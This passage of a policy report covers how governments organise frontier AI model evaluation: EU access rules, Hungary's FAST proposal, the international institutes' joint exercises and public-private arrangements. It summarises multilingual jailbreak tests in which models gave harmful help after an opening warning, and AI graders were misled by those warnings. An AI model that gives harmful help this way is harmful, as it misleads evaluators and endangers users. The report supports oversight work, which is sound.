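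A separate "blueprint", also due by the end of 2026, will advise developers on how to give European organisations access to models with advanced hacking skills. It will create no new duties. The most useful part may be its plan for what the EU will do if a company or a foreign government withdraws access, as happened in June.

### Embedded evaluators and Hungary's proposal

On 27 November the AI Office invited experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission asks whether evaluators should see internal-only models, deployment logs and incident records, when a developer may redact or delay a report, and who should grade evaluators. It also asks how to credit work that evaluators did under confidentiality agreements, which matters because much of the best experience is secret.

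The workshop could have legal consequences even though it gives nobody a right to enter a developer's offices, because Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. If experts and developers come to regard embedding as state of the art for some risks, the Office could argue that a developer that refuses it does not meet this requirement. A developer would probably contest this, particularly while embedding is still being piloted.

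Hungary wants to go much further. In October it circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. According to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), the team would join developers' work during development and testing, assess risks, and slow or stop work on a model it judged too dangerous. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that independent evaluators would be mandatory in frontier laboratories. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, argues that companies' voluntary promises aren't enough.

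Tanács is right that voluntary access is weak, since OpenAI's pilots turned out much narrower than its promise. But Article 93 lets the Commission restrict a model's availability in the EU, not halt its development, so FAST would need a new law to halt development. Even with such a law, most frontier development happens in the United States, where EU officials have no authority, so the EU's leverage would still come from controlling access to its market.

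Letting the same people evaluate a model and stop it also has drawbacks. Employees may say less to a visitor who can shut down their project, and a team with that power would attract political pressure from 27 governments. A more workable version would have FAST assess and report, and leave any restriction to the Commission under Article 93. Hungary also wants security-cleared evaluators, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. They would be valuable in either version because they could work with secrets that most private evaluators can't see.

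EU ministers discussed AI safety on 1 December. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said that Europe should help build an international framework, while other ministers put more weight on cybersecurity and investment. At the time, Hungary was one of six countries that had not chosen a national authority for the AI Act.

### What is still missing

The most urgent need is a permanent team, at the AI Office or under contract to it, that can begin testing within days of getting a model. The Office could start building a collection of tests and past scores like Britain's without waiting for the 2027 body, using models that anyone can buy or download. It could also choose experts in advance for appointment under Article 92, check their conflicts of interest and arrange their security clearance, so that it wouldn't have to find and vet them when an evaluation was urgent.

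The EU also needs standard terms for access. ENISA and Anthropic spent the summer negotiating security arrangements, and the next developer shouldn't have to start from scratch. The terms could specify where the model runs, who sees the queries, how evaluators report a dangerous finding and when the developer must answer. Standard terms would make it easier to recognise when a developer is refusing access, and the Commission could then move sooner from requesting access to demanding it.

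Employees need a safe way to tell the AI Office what information to request. The Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with developers to report possible violations. Their reports could reveal an unannounced model or a safeguard that doesn't work, which officials would struggle to find through document requests. But EU rules probably do little to protect an engineer in San Francisco from dismissal, so the Office will have to guard its sources' identities carefully.

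Europe also lacks an agreed procedure for emergencies. Before a November summit on AI, Finland and Estonia called for EU-level measures to respond to serious AI incidents and for an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Hungary wants national contact points that developers could alert if they lost control of a model. An EU procedure should specify who receives ENISA's findings, how quickly the AI Office must decide whether to act, and who warns hospitals and power companies in the meantime.

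None of this would protect Europe from another American export directive. If the US government forbids a developer from sharing a model with foreigners, the developer can't lawfully give it to the AI Office, and a fine wouldn't change that. The Commission could bar the model from the EU market, but the directive would already have kept it out. European evaluators would need an exemption agreed with the US government in advance.

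## Sharing evaluation between countries

Most countries have no frontier developer, and few have a market large enough to make a foreign developer grant them access to its models, but their citizens use the same models. A government in this position could build its own institute, but it would spend much of the money repeating work that Britain and the United States have already done. It could also help the bigger institutes test models in its country's languages. None of those institutes has native speakers of every language in which people use AI, and a safeguard that works in English may not work in Kiswahili.

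Tasks and software are the easiest to share because copying them takes almost no effort. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a joint exercise that used code from the US institute to run hacking tasks, although the United States did not take part. Countries can also lend staff, such as native speakers who check translations and grade answers. Results are harder to share because the recipient has to trust how someone else produced them. Access to unreleased models is the hardest to share because the developer decides who gets it and the developer's government may object.

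### The network and its ten members

Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations that would help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

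The network's members want different things from it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the US institute will keep advocating for American interests there. Governments usually promote their own interests in standards bodies, so a small member should treat the network's guidance as a negotiated text.

The network completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), in July 2026. It covers existing tests that software can grade, which new evaluators will probably run first. It leaves out agents, safeguard testing, uplift studies, building new tests and interpreting results, so it covers little of the hardest work in evaluating a frontier model. Agents are the priority for the next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and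 open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Three joint exercises

The network has published three joint exercises. The roles below follow the coding by Adan and colleagues.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they tested | One open-weight model on maths, reading and multilingual knowledge | Safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages; cybersecurity | Agents facing fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages; agents on hacking tasks |
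| Who led | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), Britain (cybersecurity) | Singapore (fraud and leaks), Britain (cybersecurity) |
| Who ran models | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Britain, Japan, Australia | Singapore, Britain, Australia, EU AI Office, France, South Korea |

The November 2024 pilot used Llama-3.1 405B and some tests that were already too easy for it, because the aim was to learn how to test together. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore's first score was 89.9% and the American score was 96.4%, although both teams had given the model the same eight worked examples. When the three institutes compared code and logs, they found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and had extracted the final number differently (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Singapore's corrected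 score was 96.2%.

Prompts also affected the results. On a reading test, the model scored 82.7 with instructions that the American team had spent extra time on and 73.3 with Britain's basic prompt. The American team also tested the model in 14 languages and found it far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the team had supplied worked examples only in English, which may have widened the gap.

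*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the multilingual tests of February 2025. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 with them. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but the gap stayed within about 10 to 15%. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. On privacy, safeguards were weaker in English than in other languages, so English results aren't a reliable upper limit for the rest.

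An AI model graded the answers and people checked its work. The AI and human grades differed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Often the tested model had begun with a warning and then given harmful help anyway, and the AI grade reflected only the warning. An institute that relied on the AI grades would have overestimated the safeguards. The human grades also have limits, because most languages had few reviewers and only one run of the test.

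Agents were harder to test. In July 2025 one model passed an average of 46% of the fraud and leakage tasks and the other passed 23%. Not every failure was a dangerous act, because refusing a harmless request also counted as a failure, as did being unable to use the tools in some tasks. Translation introduced further errors. The institutes had to translate about 1,000 simulated tools as well as the tasks, and they sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, which then failed. With 156 tasks per language, a 40% pass rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so most of the smaller differences between languages could be due to chance. Automatic graders disagreed with people on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language.

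In the hacking tests, running each task more than five times did little to reduce uncertainty about success rates. One model used up its token budget in about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder tasks, but doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely helped. UK AISI later got very different results with larger budgets, so evaluators should check whether a larger budget helps each new model.

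### Taking part and being in charge

Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the July exercise, with the tools to go with them. It also translated the tests into Kiswahili, graded the answers and helped to analyse the hacking runs. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, under its own scoring rules. Adan and colleagues built a framework, PAAI, to describe arrangements like this one:

- Power has two parts. Authority over design means deciding which harms to test, with which tasks and scoring rules. Authority over infrastructure means controlling the compute, data, funding and access to models.
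- Access covers the terms on which an evaluator gets those resources, including how long they last and who can withdraw them.
- Adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous enough and suits the place it is meant to inform.
- Independence is the ability to choose what to test, publish the findings, and repeat and continue the work without anyone's approval.

The two parts of power give four possible positions:

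| | Controls infrastructure | Does not control infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Controls design** | Constrained independence | Dependent innovation |
| **Does not control design** | Execution without design | Extractive collaboration |

Adan and colleagues applied this classification to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. They classed four as extractive collaboration, including a study in which hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans and researchers in Barcelona designed the study and did the analysis. They classed five as dependent innovation, including AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages but ran on time-limited credits. Only three reached constrained independence. Teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure never had more than partial independence.

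That last finding is weaker than it looks, as the researchers acknowledge. Their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat tests, so a team without infrastructure could hardly score well. The study also covers only twelve cases, too few for statistical analysis, and relies entirely on public documents.

Hardware often seems not to have been the obstacle. The Barcelona study needed one ordinary graphics card. Sunbird AI in Uganda, one of two projects with high independence, used about 20 hours on leading AI chips to study speech recognition. That would cost about $50 at the H100 price Hugging Face assumes. But Sunbird was testing models it had trained itself, so it didn't need a developer's permission.

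To find out whether these patterns were limited to poorer countries, Adan and colleagues also coded 29 records, each describing one institute's role in one joint exercise. The institutes that led an exercise always ran the models too. Kenya's role in design grew between February and July 2025, but there is no record that it ran a model in either exercise. There is also no record that Canada, a rich country, ran one, although it translated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi. By contrast, the EU AI Office ran hacking tests in July that others had designed. It may have had more say than this suggests, since Seah and colleagues write that each institute running those tests varied different settings.

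Seven of the 29 records are blank because the pilot's report names only its leaders. In the others, a role may be missing because nobody recorded it. The documents also can't show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models but couldn't, or chose to specialise.

Adan and colleagues note that automatic grading of agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and that the people best placed to notice the problem had the least control over the grading. They don't claim that one caused the other. The February exercise is a reason to be cautious about drawing that link, because Japan helped lead it and the grader's worst results were still in Japanese.

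The proposed remedies are sensible regardless. Each participant would lead the testing for at least one type of harm, including its scoring, and have direct access to models and compute. Written access terms would last several years, organisers would check automatic graders in each language, and participants could publish separately and keep using the tools. On the public record, Kenya's role in July did not fully meet any of these conditions. Direct access seems the one to ask for first, because it is cheap to provide for open-weight models and an institute that can rerun a test can find many of the other problems itself.

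### Using another country's results

A regulator in Australia may want to rely on a model evaluation by Britain's institute. *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a standard summary that would state the version tested, the evaluators' access, how they drew out the model's abilities, their statistical methods and the hazards they covered. The regulator could then decide whether the evaluation met its own standard without commissioning a second evaluation. Evaluators could still use different methods, as long as they reported them in the same way.

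UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members liked the idea of templates but had not agreed how flexible they should be. Canada's ISED warns in its guidance that a rigid template could encourage gaming.

In the 2024 pilot, the American and Singaporean teams could have filled in Christoph's headings almost identically, yet their scores were more than six points apart. A summary would not have been enough, so a regulator that intends to act on a foreign result needs the code and logs, or should rerun a sample of the tests.

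Differences in law can make a good test useless abroad. Canadian reviewers of the Cantonese tests found that one prompt, meant to get a model to infringe T.S. Eliot's copyright, no longer tested anything in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016. Norms of politeness also differ. Models answering in French, Korean, Japanese or Farsi tended to avoid a blunt refusal, which a foreign grader might mistake for compliance. Results about safeguards are therefore hard to apply in other countries. A finding that a particular version of a model can break into a computer network should be much easier to apply elsewhere, because the attack doesn't depend on which country the attacker is in.

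Confidentiality may prevent sharing altogether. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and developers, and would let the network's members receive jailbreak methods securely. An institute can share in this way only if its contract allows it. Confidentiality terms like OpenAI's for outside testers might stop it from passing on even a score. Scale AI, a private evaluator, has offered developers a way to test a model once and share the results with the network's institutes "if desired", which leaves the choice to the developer. Microsoft plans to share its testing priorities and methods through the network, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*, but methods are much less sensitive than results. Institutes should try to have their partners named as permitted recipients when they negotiate access, because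 a developer has little reason to agree after a bad result.

Even a result shared in full may not meet the recipient's legal requirements. A British finding could alert the European Commission to a danger, for example, but it would not replace an evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act.

### Specialising without becoming dependent

Christoph expects countries that import AI to find shared assurance attractive, while those with industrial ambitions may pay more to build their own expertise. Sharing can save money. For example, four countries that each needed the same four test suites, at $1 million a suite, would spend $16 million in total working alone, but $4 million if each built one suite and shared it.

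But if Singapore had been the only tester in the 2024 pilot, the official score might have been 89.9%, so some duplication is worth paying for. If each of the four countries also spent $100,000 checking each of its partners' suites, the total would be $5.2 million, still about a third of the cost of working alone.

Countries can specialise in a language or a type of risk fairly safely, since partners can copy the tests and continue if one country leaves. Relying on another country for access to models is much riskier. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Any country that had counted on Britain to test those models would also have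 had to wait for the results or go without them.

By October the British institute was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If this warning applies to the best-funded institute in the world, it applies even more to its partners, which have less funding.

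A small country should therefore specialise but keep enough capacity to check what its partners tell it. It needs a few engineers who can run open-weight models and models already on sale, some private tasks in its own languages, and the right to rerun its partners' tests. The engineers don't all have to work for the government. For the July 2025 exercise, Australia drew on its national science agency, a university and several smaller specialist groups, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*. For unreleased models, the country should seek its own agreement, even a modest one, with at least one developer, so that it still has some access if a partner loses theirs.

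## Choosing a form of public-private cooperation

Few governments have everything an evaluation needs. Developers control the models, most experienced evaluators work for private organisations, and only the state can compel cooperation. Governments and private organisations can divide the work in five main ways.

| Arrangement | Who supplies access | Who pays | Who does the work | Legal force | Who decides on publication |
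|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State institute with voluntary agreements | The developer, by consent | Taxpayers | Public employees | None | The institute, within the developer's confidentiality terms |
| Regulator that contracts private evaluators | The developer, under a legal order if necessary | Taxpayers, or the developer if the law allows | Private firms and non-profits | The regulator's powers | The regulator |
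| Licensed private evaluators whom developers must use | The developer, as a legal duty | Developers, directly or through a pooled fund | Private evaluators | The duty to undergo evaluation | The law, or the contract if the law is silent |
| Public compute and secure facilities | Nobody, for closed models | Taxpayers | Any evaluator who qualifies | None | The evaluator, within the facility's security rules |
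| Jointly governed body | Member companies, under the founding agreement | Government and companies | The body's own staff | Only what its charter provides | The board, unless the charter protects the scientists |

Governments can combine these arrangements. Britain gives its institute priority on public computers, for example.

### A state institute that relies on consent

On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to create an AI security institute, DE-AISI. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a body with no regulatory powers that will give the government technical advice, help to evaluate frontier models and work with institutes abroad. It started as a virtual institute that draws on two existing agencies, the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency, and was operating by early August.

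That is a fast start, but both agencies are regulators, and interest groups want the institute to be clearly separate from them so that developers will trust it. Germany could still separate the institute from the agencies when it decides on a permanent form. Pralle and colleagues raise the option of a limited company owned by the federal government, which could have more freedom to set pay. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, also wants salaries outside the public pay scales, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*.

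Four cities are competing to host Germany's AI security institute. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, thinks the location matters far less than the institute's mandate, its relationship to other agencies and what happens when its researchers find a serious risk. Germany cannot order a developer to fix a frontier model, because the EU's AI Office supervises those models. A serious finding might therefore never reach anyone with the power to act, unless the institute's agreements with developers name the AI Office as a permitted recipient. Even then, the developer could refuse access to the next model, as Britain found with Mythos 5.1.

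### A regulator that hires its evaluators

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can require a regulated firm to undergo a review by an independent "skilled person". Kalkar and colleagues explain that either the FCA or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. The regulator gets specialists without having to employ them. An AI regulator with this power should always appoint the reviewer itself, because a reviewer chosen by the firm would have a reason to please it.

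Kalkar and colleagues add that a regulator would have to define what triggers such a review, and that the review would come after the fact. It would be better suited to investigating an incident like the Hugging Face attack than to evaluating a model in the few weeks before its release.

A regulator that controls publication can withhold a review from the people it concerns. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned a skilled-person review of how a unit of the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The FCA received the final report in 2016 but published only summaries the following year. The reviewers were independent of the bank, but the businesses could not read the full report until Parliament's Treasury Committee published it in February 2018, more than a year after the FCA received it. A law for AI should set a publication deadline for the regulator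 as well as for the developer.

The AI Office already hires contractors. According to ITPro, the reasoning behind its cyber contract is that private firms working with France's national testing laboratory can create and update tests faster than state bodies could alone. That is probably true, but the Office's own staff still have to judge the work. Brundage and colleagues warn that overseers without independent expertise can become "rubber stamps" for the companies they oversee, and a regulator could become similarly dependent on its contractors.

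The same evaluators may also work for both the Commission and AI companies. In March 2025 the Commission was building a network of model evaluators, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission build ‘network of evaluators’*, reported that it might produce a shortlist from which both could hire. An evaluator might go easy on a developer's model when testing it for the Commission, hoping the developer would pay it to test the next one. The Commission could require a one-year gap between the two kinds of work, but while there are so few evaluators, it would have to reserve the best ones early.

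### Licensed evaluators whom developers must use

A legal duty to hire private evaluators creates demand for them, and developers' fees can fund the work, so this arrangement could grow faster than a public budget. In both finance and medicine, companies have had to hire private firms to check them, but those firms missed some very large frauds.

Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing, according to Brundage and colleagues. Andersen therefore had more to lose as a consultant than as an auditor, and it was sometimes auditing work it had helped to design. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted such consulting and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Listed companies and brokers must pay for the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees its budget.

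These reforms improved auditors' incentives, but companies still choose and pay their auditors, and the board's inspections have repeatedly found carelessness and box-ticking. In Germany, Ernst & Young approved the accounts of the payments company Wirecard for years before the company admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Brundage and colleagues conclude that audits are poor at detecting deliberate fraud, so an AI auditor should either get unusually deep access or say plainly that it has not ruled out deception.

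The medical case is closer to AI because the danger was in the product. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants by the time France took them off the market in 2010. Under European law, a manufacturer needed approval for such products from a private certifier, which it chose and paid. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had certified PIP's quality system for more than a decade. It announced its visits, and PIP hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits or examine the implants, unless they had evidence of a problem.

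The yearly audit that Illinois will require has a similar weakness, since the auditor doesn't have to test a model. A law could close this gap by letting auditors choose, without notice, which models and records to examine, and check that customers are using the same model the auditors evaluated.

Europe's response to PIP also led to a shortage of certifiers. A 2017 regulation made surprise visits compulsory and set stricter standards for certifiers. Too few qualified in time, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for older devices, partly because certifiers could not handle the workload. A strict requirement to use licensed AI evaluators could fail in the same way if it took effect before enough evaluators were licensed. Lawmakers would then have to delay the requirement or license weak applicants.

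### Public computers and secure rooms

Europe already has much of the hardware for the fourth arrangement. By spring 2026 it had 19 AI factories and 13 smaller "antennas" that extend access to other regions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. A secure room beside these machines would let a university team studying open-weight models handle hazardous results without building its own room.

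However, a government could spend years building an excellent facility and find that no developer would let evaluators use its closed models there. The EU's planned criteria for access to advanced models could help some evaluators. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ παρουσιάζει σχέδιο δράσης για AI και κυβερνοασφάλεια* (2026) lists those the criteria will cover: EU institutions, national authorities, cybersecurity providers, research bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. A university could presumably qualify as a research body, but their purpose is cybersecurity, so a team that studies manipulation or biological weapons might not get access.

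*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) suggests that public bodies negotiate model access on behalf of private evaluators. This would make a shared facility much more useful, because one agreement could cover every team that meets the facility's security standard, and a developer would find it harder to punish one team for an unwelcome result.

### A body that government and industry govern together

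The Health Effects Institute in the United States studies the harm from air pollution, with funding from both the Environmental Protection Agency and the world's vehicle makers. According to Kalkar and colleagues, its separate research and review committees evaluate projects independently of the sponsors and of each other. The agency and the companies can then each accept findings they would have distrusted if the other alone had paid for them.

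An AI version would need the same separation, written into its charter, and companies should have no vote. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), a set of proposals from independent experts, followed this rule in its own drafting, which industry experts could comment on but not vote on or veto.

Such a body can still fail if its members stop paying, its board cannot agree, or the companies that most need scrutiny never join. The International Accord, through which clothing brands pay for factory safety programmes, also depends on brands choosing to sign. A board that represents governments and rival companies may take months to agree on a question, during which a developer may release two models. A joint body is therefore better suited to checking methods and collecting incident reports than to judging a model before release.

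France, Germany and the Commission have also planned a public-private non-profit to build frontier models. *Frontier AI initiative*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that such a body needs a mix of technical and political leaders and should avoid decisions by consensus. This is also good advice for a joint evaluation body, but Europe should not put the two in the same organisation, because the evaluators would then work for a developer.

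### Sorting the tasks

A government can use different arrangements for different tests. Thurnherr and colleagues describe four ways to develop an evaluation: a state institute does it alone, the institute works with contracted experts, third parties do it with grants, or an AI company does it. They refer to nine criteria for choosing among these, but number only eight. Four concern the risk and four the method:

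- what specialist knowledge the risk demands
- whether developers of the test need secret information
- how urgently anyone needs the test
- whose incentives match the public's interest in preventing the harm
- how much access to the model the method takes
- what development costs
- what technical skill the method demands
- how easily someone else can verify that the test works

The criteria apply in two steps. The first is to identify who can do the work, which can exclude anyone without a security clearance or enough model access. The second is to choose among those who remain, based on their speed and independence. A company with a conflict of interest may still be acceptable if a public body could quickly detect a bad test.

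The second and fourth rows of this table follow examples in Thurnherr and colleagues' memo. The others apply its criteria to new cases.

| Test or tool | What settles the choice | Who should develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Help with designing nuclear weapons | Secret information | State institute alone |
| Detailed bioweapon instructions, with deep model access | Secret information, access and scale of harm | State institute alone |
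| Attacks on power-station equipment | Specialists work outside government, but some details are secret | State institute with contracted experts |
| Whether public information from a model helps a biology novice | Rare knowledge, few secrets | Several grant-funded teams, perhaps also AI companies under a legal duty |
| General software for running tests | Many users can check it | Grant-funded teams |
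| Routine checks on every small update | Speed and constant access; others can verify the results | The developer, with outside spot checks |

Urgency can change who should build a test. If a new model suddenly makes some kind of attack plausible and nobody has a good test for it, Thurnherr and colleagues would give the work to whoever can finish first. The institute could verify or replace the test later.

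Running a study of how much a model helps novices takes many volunteers and, for a reliable result about capability, a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The memo is too optimistic when it describes developing these studies as fairly cheap and says they don't require extensive model access unless the model will be open-source. That may be true of writing the study plan, but a government that funds only the development could be left with a good test it can't run.

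*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) divides auditing into three steps: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. The paper compares nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation, finance and telecommunications. Public bodies did more of the work themselves where information was sensitive, claims were costly to verify, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. The American government is heavily involved in all three steps for aircraft, but for radio devices private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check the auditors.

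Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical AI evaluations, especially those that need access beyond a model's outputs. They would leave governance audits, security audits and standard benchmarks mostly to private firms under public oversight. This division is sensible for secret or dangerous work. But the study records who audits in each industry without assessing how well the audits work. Aviation is an awkward model because a public body can be formally in charge of every step while the company does most of the checking. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing came to certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX on the government's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who did this certification perceived "undue pressure" from management.

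### How many people a European body would need

The following example is illustrative. Suppose that a European body evaluates eight major releases a year in four risk areas, and that four people spend six weeks on each area:

8 releases × 4 areas × 4 people × 6 weeks = 768 person-weeks

At 44 working weeks a year, this comes to about 17.5 full-time staff just to run evaluations. The body also has to build tests and do research, which depends more on the number of risk areas than on the number of releases, so the example adds four researchers per area, or 16 in all. One manager, security officer or other support worker for every four technical staff brings the total to about 42.

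If each person costs €200,000 a year with overheads, the staff cost €8.4 million. Tokens and servers add €3.2 million, assuming €100,000 for each risk area in each release, which covers ordinary tests and one search for misbehaviour that occurs once in 1,000 short attempts. Outside experts and human baselines add another €1 million, bringing the total to about €12.6 million a year. The Commission's tender for all the AI Office's risk contractors was worth €9 million.

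The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Total staff | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | €12.6 million |
| Half the releases get only a one-week check, with a tenth of the compute | 33 | €9.3 million |
| Each person costs €300,000 | 42 | €16.7 million |
| Each evaluation takes 12 weeks | 64 | €16.9 million |
| Each risk area takes 12 people | 85 | €21.3 million |
| The body evaluates 24 releases | 85 | €27.7 million |
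| Compute costs €800,000 for each area in each release | 42 | €35.0 million |

Compute has the largest effect on cost. The same search for rare misbehaviour would cost roughly €800,000 on long software tasks. If the body expects to run many such searches, it should negotiate free or discounted tokens before it considers salary costs.

The number of releases and the size of each team affect staffing most. Eight releases a year is a low figure, since a laboratory that releases a model every two months produces six, and four such laboratories would produce 24. The body would reduce staffing most by deciding carefully which releases need a full evaluation.

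Four people per risk area may also be too few. Stein and colleagues assumed that some audits would need up to a dozen people to collect evidence about a single threat. They also estimated that expert red teaming of one model could eventually take 10 to 100 people a month. At the top of that range, red teaming one model would take about 430 person-weeks, more than half of the example's yearly total.

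Stein and colleagues also estimate that a whole public body would need hundreds of auditing staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States, but this estimate is less useful for planning. They reached it partly by scaling the staff of other American regulators to an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue. This gave fewer than 30 people if AI resembled securities ratings, and up to 2,000 if it resembled cybersecurity at nuclear plants. The figures date from early 2024, and Stein and colleagues call them rough.

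Averages also understate the staff needed in the busiest weeks. Each release in the example occupies 16 people for six weeks, so three simultaneous releases would need 48, well above the body's 33 or so technical staff. Hiring enough permanent staff for that peak would leave many of them underused later. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited outside experts on framework agreements, which settle terms in advance. This would work well here, with permanent staff doing the secret work and judging the results, and contractors running the tests that need no clearance.

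### A market, an institute or both

European proposals differ mainly in how much of this work they would give to private evaluators. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) set out the position of interface, a European think tank, while the EU was drafting its Code of Practice. It proposed that developers use outside assessors by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. The AI Office would accredit the assessors. The EU and its member states would help create a market through grants and competitions, and explore building public evaluation capacity. The final Code contains a similar exemption for failed searches.

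The best argument for requiring developers to pay for an independent assessment is that it would help the companies that build products on frontier models. A large car maker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a European start-up has to take an American model on the developer's terms. Thousands of small companies could use the result of a single assessment, and they might use a model for more important work if they had evidence of its faults.

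Soder and Oueslati's appeal to precedent is weaker. They correctly point out that the EU requires outside assessment of medical devices, but PIP's implants were sold under that system. They also cite a forecast that AI assurance will be worth $276 billion a year by 2030. But evaluators of frontier models have only a few possible customers, so losing one could ruin a small firm. A legal duty would do little for independence unless someone other than the developer chose the evaluator.

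Bitkom prefers a state institute as close as possible to Britain's, with top technical staff, secure infrastructure and political support at the highest level. Such an institute can test for dangers that private firms lack the clearance to study, and it doesn't need repeat business. But if many of the EU's 27 members followed Germany, they would compete for the same few experts and ask the same few developers for access. Germany could reduce this overlap by lending staff to the AI Office and sharing tests with other countries' institutes. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn that a state institute can become a "single point of failure" if its budget falls.

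The Commission wants both a stronger regulator and a European evaluation industry. According to ECO, the Commission thinks Europe could lead the world in evaluating AI for cybersecurity because Europe already has excellent specialists. It also plans to fund a European evaluation capacity for 2027. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, whose contributors include the former EU competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager, similarly recommends bringing leading AI expertise into European institutions and making Europe the global market leader in testing and safety technology, according to Krone's *Experten-Papier*.

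The two aims can conflict. A government that wants to export testing services has a reason to promote its own firms, and those firms will want developers as customers. Officials who judge the quality of evaluations should therefore not also be responsible for the industry's sales. Certification raises a similar problem. IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) reports that an industrial plan Commission President Ursula von der Leyen received on 30 November treats certification of AI models as one of four key conditions for faster adoption. A certificate would reassure buyers, but evaluators cannot yet certify a frontier model as safe. A dated report on specific claims would be less convenient for buyers, but it would not overstate what the evaluators had established.

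The case for both an institute and a market is stronger than the case for either alone. Private evaluators can add staff quickly and try different methods, but a government without its own experts can't tell which of them are good. Several of the researchers who propose such a mix work together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Oueslati, for instance, contributed to the interface statement and to both studies of how to divide the work.

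### Matching the arrangement to the shortage

A government should first find out what it lacks, since each arrangement assumes that something else is already in place.

1. **Access.** If developers refuse access or might withdraw it, a regulator should get the legal power to demand it and to hire evaluators. A country whose market is too small for that threat to work should seek voluntary agreements through an institute.
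2. **Secret knowledge.** If a test depends on classified information, a state institute should build and run it, even if private evaluators do everything else.
3. **People.** If there are too few evaluators, the government should offer grants and contracts that last several years. It should make licensed evaluation compulsory only when there are enough good teams to cover the expected releases, which a calculation like the one above can estimate.
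4. **Steady income.** If good evaluators exist but depend on donations or on the developers they test, a legal duty and a pooled fund would give them reliable work.
5. **Computing.** If evaluators have models but not the machines to study them, public compute will help. If they lack the models, the government should negotiate access before it builds anything.
6. **Agreed methods.** If companies and officials dispute each other's tests, a jointly governed body can run comparisons and publish them. It should leave decisions about particular models to someone else.

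A government with several shortages should address access to models first, because staff and computers are of little use for testing a closed model without it. Under any arrangement, the government also needs a few experts of its own who can judge an evaluation, and an official who must act on serious findings.

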